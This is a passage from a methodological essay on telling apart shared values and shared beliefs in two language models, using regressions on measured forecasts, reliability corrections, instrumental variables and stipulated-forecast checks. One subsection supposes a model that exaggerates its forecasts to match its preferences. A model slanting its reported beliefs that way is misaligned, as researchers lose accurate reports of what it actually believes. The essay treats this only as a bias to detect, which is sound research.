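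One test regresses A's utilities on both A's and B's forecasts. If A acts on its own beliefs, the coefficient on its own forecasts should be close to its weight, and the coefficient on B's should be close to zero. In the one-consequence example, with 40 policies, those coefficients would be 0.8 and 0, each with a standard error of about 0.16, which is precise enough to distinguish them. If the beliefs correlated at 0.98 instead of 0.8, the standard error would be about 0.48, and the researcher could not tell whether A responds to its own forecasts, to B's, or to a common opinion that both reflect.

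A Shapley split would hide this uncertainty. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) gives the example of several perfectly correlated predictors, only one of which affects the outcome. The Shapley value divides the credit equally among them, even though nobody could tell from the data which one matters. An ordinary confidence interval for the effect of a single predictor would be infinitely wide, which the paper presents as the appropriate answer.

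The prediction under common forecasts is also a weaker test when the models' beliefs are nearly identical. If A and B already expect the same effects, giving them the same forecasts changes almost nothing, and the result depends on the same policies and regressions as before. Adding similar policies improves precision only slowly. At a correlation of 0.98, the researcher would need about 360 policies to get the precision that 40 provide at 0.8. Policies on which the models' forecasts differ are far more useful, and if there are too few of them, the researcher can supply different forecasts in the prompt.

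## How errors in the belief measures distort the result

The calculations so far assume that the measured beliefs are the models' real beliefs, but every measurement contains some error. Depending on the kind of error, the analysis can find shared values where the models share only beliefs, or miss values they do share.

### Random error leaves agreement behind

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the problem. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, and in their simulation of 120 summer days the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the correlation was still 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the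 simulation, controlling for these ratings left a spurious link 92 percent of the time.

In the comparison of models, the two utilities correspond to sales and deaths, and the forecasts correspond to temperature. The one-consequence example again has weights of 0.8, beliefs of variance 1 that correlate at 0.8, and remainders of variance 0.36, so each utility still has a variance of 1. This time the remainders are unrelated, so the true residual agreement is 0 and raw agreement is 0.512.

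The researcher sees only a measured belief m, which equals the belief b plus a random error e. If the reliability is R, m has a variance of 1/R. The regression then gives a fitted weight of

$$\hat w=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u,m)}{\operatorname{Var}(m)}=\frac{0.8}{1/R}=0.8R$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. Because the fitted weight is too small, subtracting the predicted part of the utility leaves some of the belief behind:

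$$\hat r=u-0.8R\,m=0.8(1-R)\,b-0.8R\,e+r$$

If the two models' errors are unrelated, the leftover beliefs are the only thing their remainders have in common. Their covariance and variance are

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat r_A,\hat r_B)=0.512\,(1-R)^2,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat r)=1-0.64R$$

With a reliability of 0.9, the covariance is 0.512 × 0.01 = 0.005 and the variance is 0.424, so the measured residual agreement is 0.01. With a reliability of 0.4, the covariance is 0.512 × 0.36 = 0.184 and the variance is 0.744, so the measured residual agreement is 0.25. The example in the previous section also had a residual agreement of 0.25, but there the beliefs were measured perfectly and the models really shared part of their remainders.

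The cross terms, which signal badly measured forecasts or a missing effect, help distinguish these cases. They were zero in the earlier example, but here they contribute 0.25 of the 0.512 total, while measured beliefs and weights contribute 0.08 and the remainders 0.18.

Adding more policies narrows the interval around 0.25 but doesn't move the estimate towards 0. Westfall and Yarkoni found that larger samples make false positives more likely, because the spurious association becomes easier to detect. With 3,000 observations, correlations of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.4, a test that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time gave one 48 percent of the time.

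Noise in the measure of one belief also distorts the estimated weights on others. Suppose a model cares about evictions, with a weight of 0.8, and doesn't care how often tenants move. Its forecasts of the two have equal variances and correlate at 0.5. If the researcher measures the forecasts of moves perfectly but the forecasts of evictions with a reliability of 0.4, the regression gives both a weight of 0.27. The model appears to care equally about both because the forecasts of moves partly stand in for the badly measured forecasts of evictions.

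### Errors that the models share

Two models can make the same error. For example, a phrase in the question may lead both to overestimate evictions under one policy but not another. With a reliability of 0.4, each error has a variance of 1.5. If the errors correlate at 0.5, their covariance is 0.75. Each remainder contains −0.32 times its model's error, so the shared errors add 0.32² × 0.75 = 0.077 to the covariance of the remainders. This brings the covariance to 0.261, and dividing by 0.744 gives a residual agreement of 0.35.

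| Reliability | Fitted weight | Reported agreement, unrelated errors | Reported agreement, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

At high reliability, shared errors are the larger problem. They also shrink the cross terms, which makes them a weaker warning. In the example with a reliability of 0.4, the cross terms fall from 0.25 to 0.09. If the errors correlated at 0.8, as the beliefs do, the cross terms would disappear and the reported agreement would be 0.41.

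Another warning sign is a correlation between two models' measured beliefs that is higher than the reliability of the measures. If the errors are independent, the correlation can't exceed the reliability (or the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities, if they differ). In the example, the correlation is 0.62 and the reliability is 0.4, so the models must share some error. This check works only if the reliability estimate counts the shared error as error. If both wordings of the question mislead a model in the same way, the researcher will mistake that error for part of the model's belief.

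Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found shared errors in a simpler setting, where they compared two scores of how hard each training image is for a neural network. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors correlated at 0.28, so Li and Ni took the scores from different runs. The equivalent here is to measure model A's beliefs with one wording and model B's with another, though this method has the same limits as it did for preferences.

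### Reports shaped to fit the preference

Random error in measuring a model's beliefs makes the control for them too weak, but the control is too strong if the model shapes its forecasts to fit its preferences. Suppose a model dislikes rent limits for reasons unrelated to their effects and exaggerates the harm it expects from them. Controlling for that forecast also removes some of the dislike that doesn't come from its beliefs about those effects.

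Take the same two models, but let their remainders correlate at 0.25, so that the true residual covariance is 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09. In the extreme case, each report equals the belief plus the whole remainder:

$$m=b+r,\qquad \hat w=\frac{0.8+0.36}{1+0.36}=0.853$$

The utility is 0.8b + r, so subtracting 0.853m leaves

$$\hat r=-0.053\,b+0.147\,r$$

The covariance of these remainders is 0.053² × 0.8 + 0.147² × 0.09 = 0.004, less than a twentieth of the true figure. But their variance is only 0.011, so the residual correlation rises to 0.40. The regression has removed nearly all the variation, and what is left partly reflects beliefs, which correlate more strongly than the remainders do.

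| Share of the remainder in the report | Residual covariance | Residual correlation | Variance in utility explained by the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.090 | 0.25 | 64% |
| Half | 0.035 | 0.30 | 88% |
| All | 0.004 | 0.40 | 99% |

The researcher should report both the residual covariance and the residual correlation, because either alone would mislead. Judged by the covariance, the models seem to agree on almost nothing apart from their forecasts, while the correlation makes their agreement seem greater than it is. Together, the two figures show that the agreement concerns about 1 percent of the variation in the utilities, which is too little to interpret.

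The rise to 0.40 also depends on the report copying the remainder exactly. Part of the remainder is noise in the answers to the preference questions, which a forecast made in a separate conversation can't copy. If the noise has a variance of 0.10 and the report copies everything else, the residual correlation falls to 0.03. The covariance is about 0.004 in both cases.

Reliability estimates won't reveal a consistent slant. Neither will the fitted weight, since 0.853 is close to the true 0.8. A better clue is forecasts that explain an implausibly large share of the utility, such as the 99 percent here. Comparing the forecasts with the advice to the cement supplier can also help.

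### Consequences missing from the questionnaire

Even perfect belief measures cover only the effects listed in the questionnaire. Suppose both models also care about homelessness, with a weight of 0.3, but the questionnaire doesn't ask about it. If their beliefs about homelessness have a variance of 1, correlate at 0.8 and are unrelated to the listed effect, they add 0.3² × 0.8 = 0.072 to the covariance of the remainders. If the remainders still have a total variance of 0.36 and share nothing else, residual agreement is 0.072/0.36 = 0.20. This agreement would look like an attachment to something other than consequences, but new evidence about homelessness could change it.

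Sometimes the missing effect is related to a listed one. A model that expects fewer evictions will probably also expect less homelessness. If the two forecasts correlate at 0.5, the regression attributes part of the concern about homelessness to evictions, and the weight on evictions rises from 0.8 to 0.95. Less of the missing effect then stays in the remainder, but the weight on evictions is wrong.

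The researcher can't measure an effect that nobody thought of, but can work out how much weight it would need to explain the result. If the models' beliefs about a missing effect correlate at 0.8, the effect would need a weight w of about 0.34 to produce the whole residual covariance of 0.09 (0.8w² = 0.09). Two unrelated missing effects would need weights of only 0.24 each. If several listed effects have weights that large, it would be unwise to interpret the residual agreement as shared values.

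### Correcting for the error

If the researcher has repeated measures, the simplest correction divides the fitted weight by the reliability. In the example with a reliability of 0.4, this gives 0.32/0.4 = 0.8, the true weight. The researcher then recalculates the covariance of the remainders with the corrected weights:

$$C=\operatorname{Cov}(u_A,u_B)-w_A\operatorname{Cov}(m_A,u_B)-w_B\operatorname{Cov}(u_A,m_B)+w_Aw_B\operatorname{Cov}(m_A,m_B)$$

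With unrelated errors, C = 0.512 − 0.512 − 0.512 + 0.512 = 0, so the false agreement disappears. The variance also needs correcting, because each measured belief adds its own error to the remainder. The variance of the true beliefs is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, so the variance of the remainder is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

This correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the beliefs, to the remainders and to the other model's errors. If the two models' errors correlate at 0.5, the last term becomes 0.64 × 1.55 = 0.992 and C becomes 0.48. Dividing by 0.36 then gives an impossible correlation of 1.33. The uncorrected estimate of 0.35 is also wrong, but by much less.

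A poor estimate of reliability can also produce impossible results. Li and Ni applied the standard correction, which divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, within each of 100 classes of images. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and using the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval so that the correction is more likely to be too small than too large. In simulations with 50 units and a reliability of 0.2, their rule left the correlation uncorrected 87 percent of the time. With 500 units, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. A list of 40 policies is much closer in size to the smaller simulation, although a careful questionnaire should have a reliability above 0.2.

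### Using one measure as an instrument for another

An instrument is a second variable that is related to the true belief but not to the error in the first measure. With two measures of the same belief, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u,m_2)}{\operatorname{Cov}(m_1,m_2)}$$

If the errors are independent, the covariance between the measures equals the variance of the belief, so the result is 0.8/1 = 0.8. The researcher doesn't need to know either measure's reliability. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed techniques of this kind for experiments that measure the same trait more than once. They applied these techniques to repeated surveys of Caltech students and report that the results of three classic experiments changed substantially.

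Obviously related instrumental variables (ORIV) is a method that uses each of two measures as an instrument for the other and combines the two estimates. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) applied it to scores that two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, gave to occupations, on the assumption that the models' errors were independent. That assumption is doubtful for two models from one developer. The test described here concerns each model's own beliefs, so a second model can't serve as an instrument, and both measures have to come from the same model.

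The remainder still contains the error in m₁ after the researcher corrects the weight. To remove this error from the variance, the researcher computes one remainder with each measure and takes the covariance between them. In the example, each remainder has a variance of 1.32, but their covariance is 0.36, which is the true variance. If the models' true residual covariance is 0.09, their residual agreement is 0.09/0.36 = 0.25, but dividing by 1.32 would give 0.07.

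*Embrace the Noise* (Dong and Millimet, 2023) points out that the instrumental estimate is also biased, although the bias disappears as the sample grows. It argues that ignoring measurement error in a covariate is sometimes fine. In the example, with a reliability of 0.9 and unrelated errors, ignoring it shifts the estimate by only 0.01, and a correction based on 40 policies could easily introduce a larger error.

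### Stated and probed beliefs as two measures

A stated belief and a probed belief can serve as the two measures if they concern the same event and their errors have different sources. The probe therefore should not be trained on the model's stated forecasts, because it would reproduce their errors. This rules out one of the better ways to train a probe for contested questions. The researcher should also read the activations before the model writes its answer and word the question differently for each measure.

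Even then, both measures may partly reflect approval of a policy instead of belief. If each measure has a reliability of 0.4 and their errors correlate at 0.5, the covariance between the measures is 1.75 instead of 1, and the estimated weight is 0.46. If both measures contain the whole remainder, the instrumental-variable estimate is 1.16/1.36 = 0.853, the same as in ordinary regression.

Swapping which measure serves as the instrument can reveal some of these problems. Suppose the stated belief contains the whole remainder and the probed belief contains only random error. The estimated weight is 0.8, which is correct, when the probed belief is the instrument, but 1.16 when the stated belief is. The two estimates should match if both measures are on the same scale and their errors are independent of each other and of the remainder. They would also match if both measures were equally biased,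 so a match doesn't rule out a problem.

The advice to the cement supplier gives a third measure of the number of new homes. The researcher can estimate the weight on stated beliefs twice, once with the probe as the instrument and once with the advice. The scale of an instrument cancels out of the formula, so it doesn't matter that advice isn't a number of homes. In the example with correlated errors, the probe gives 0.46, and the advice gives 0.8 if its errors are independent. Such a large gap means at least one instrument is invalid.

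### Latent-variable models and bounds

A latent-variable model treats the belief as hidden and each answer, probe reading or piece of advice as a noisy measure of it. It estimates the weights, the error variances and the agreement between the remainders together. With enough measures, it can also allow particular errors to correlate, such as those from answers that share a wording. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend this approach over ordinary regression, but found that it needs far more data when a control is noisy. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3, it needed about 80 observations with a perfectly measured control, 180 with a reliability of 0.8 and 1,200 with a reliability of 0.4. These figures assume that the control is strongly related to the other predictor, as it is when models have similar beliefs.

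A latent-variable model that wrongly assumes independent errors can greatly understate its uncertainty. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked each of seven models ten times whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. On the balanced half of their benchmark, ten judgments carried as much information as only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard model that assumed independence produced 95 percent intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers, but none of the 42 contained the rate calculated from human labels. Adding one parameter for the correlation between repeated judgments raised coverage to 90 percent on the balanced half.

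That study measured error against the correct answer, which exaggerates the error in measuring what a model believes. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times may believe that answer. But a misleading question could also produce the same wrong answer each time, so repeating the question doesn't show which is the cause.

With only one measure, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities. In the example with unrelated errors and a true reliability of 0.4, the results are:

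| Assumed reliability | Corrected weight | Residual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.07 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | Impossible |

Assuming a reliability that is too low is more dangerous here than assuming one that is too high. The last row is impossible because the beliefs would explain more than all the variance in the utilities, so the data rule out a reliability below 0.26. *A Framework for Eliciting, Incorporating, and Disciplining Identification Beliefs in Linear Models* (DiTraglia and García-Jimeno, 2020) urges researchers to state their assumptions about measurement error and instrument validity together, since each constrains the other. *Assessing Measurement Error in Linear Instrumental Variables Models* (Li, 2025) derives bounds for cases where the error is related to the true variable, to other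 predictors or to the instrument.

The researcher can bound the effect of shared errors in a similar way, by correcting for each plausible error correlation. In the example where the errors correlate at 0.5 and the reliability is 0.4, assuming a correlation of 0.4 gives a residual agreement of 0.27, while assuming 0.6 gives −0.27, and the researcher is unlikely to know the correlation that precisely. With a reliability of 0.9, every assumed correlation from 0 to 1 gives a residual agreement between −0.10 and 0.10. Improving the questions that measure belief therefore helps much more than using a more sophisticated correction.

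### Checking the result with supplied forecasts

The researcher can also test the decomposition without relying on the measured beliefs. To do this, the researcher gives every model the same stipulated effects for each policy and asks for its preferences again. The stipulated effects should vary as widely across policies as the models' own forecasts did, and should be unrelated to those forecasts. Before asking, the researcher calculates and records a prediction of each model's new preferences by applying its fitted weights to the stipulated effects and adding back its remainders.

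In the first example, where the models share only their forecasts and weights, giving both the same forecasts should raise their agreement from 0.51 to 0.64. A researcher who measured beliefs with a reliability of 0.4 would instead predict that agreement falls to about 0.34. The fitted weight of 0.32 contributes only 0.10 to the covariance and the remainders contribute 0.18, so the predicted agreement is 0.28/0.85, which comes to about 0.34 when calculated from unrounded values.

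It is also useful to give the two models unrelated forecasts, or opposite ones:

| Forecasts supplied to the two models | Agreement predicted from the noisy measures | Agreement that would occur |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Unrelated | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Opposite | 0.10 | −0.64 |

When the models receive unrelated forecasts, any agreement must come from the remainders, so this version tests residual agreement most directly. If the prompt omits a consequence such as homelessness, it would still contribute to the agreement, because the models can still form similar beliefs about it. The researcher can then supply homelessness figures too and see whether the agreement falls.

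The test works only if the models accept the stipulations. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models respond to an answer supplied by a tool, a document or a user. Models more readily adopted an answer that they already considered likely. In their description, the final log-odds of the supplied answer against an alternative are

$$\text{final log-odds}=\lambda\times\text{prior log-odds}+\text{effect of the evidence}$$

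A model that follows Bayes' rule has λ = 1. On arithmetic problems, λ was between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models, so they gave their prior views some weight, but less than Bayes' rule requires. If a model reads that a rent limit will double the number of new homes, it may settle on a figure between that claim and its own earlier forecast.

If models only partly accept the stipulated forecasts, a correct decomposition can look wrong. Suppose each model averages the stipulated forecast with its own, and the two forecasts are unrelated. Agreement in the example would then be 0.42 instead of 0.64, which is closer to the mistaken prediction of 0.34.

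Asking the models whether they accept the stipulations is not enough to detect this. Kawada and Kellis found that models often adopted answers that they correctly rejected when asked to check them, at rates of 93 to 100 percent on problems with logical constraints. These rates may not apply to policy forecasts, which, unlike those problems, don't have verifiable answers. A safer check is to include the stipulated number of homes in the prompt about the cement supplier and see whether the model's advice changes as much as it should.

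Stipulating consequences may also change more than a model's beliefs, as happened when Yamin and colleagues gave probabilities to models making diagnoses. As a control, the researcher can tell each model to assume the consequences it forecast earlier. This shouldn't change its beliefs, so agreement in the example should stay at 0.51. If agreement changes, a mismatch in the main check would not by itself show that the fitted weights were wrong.
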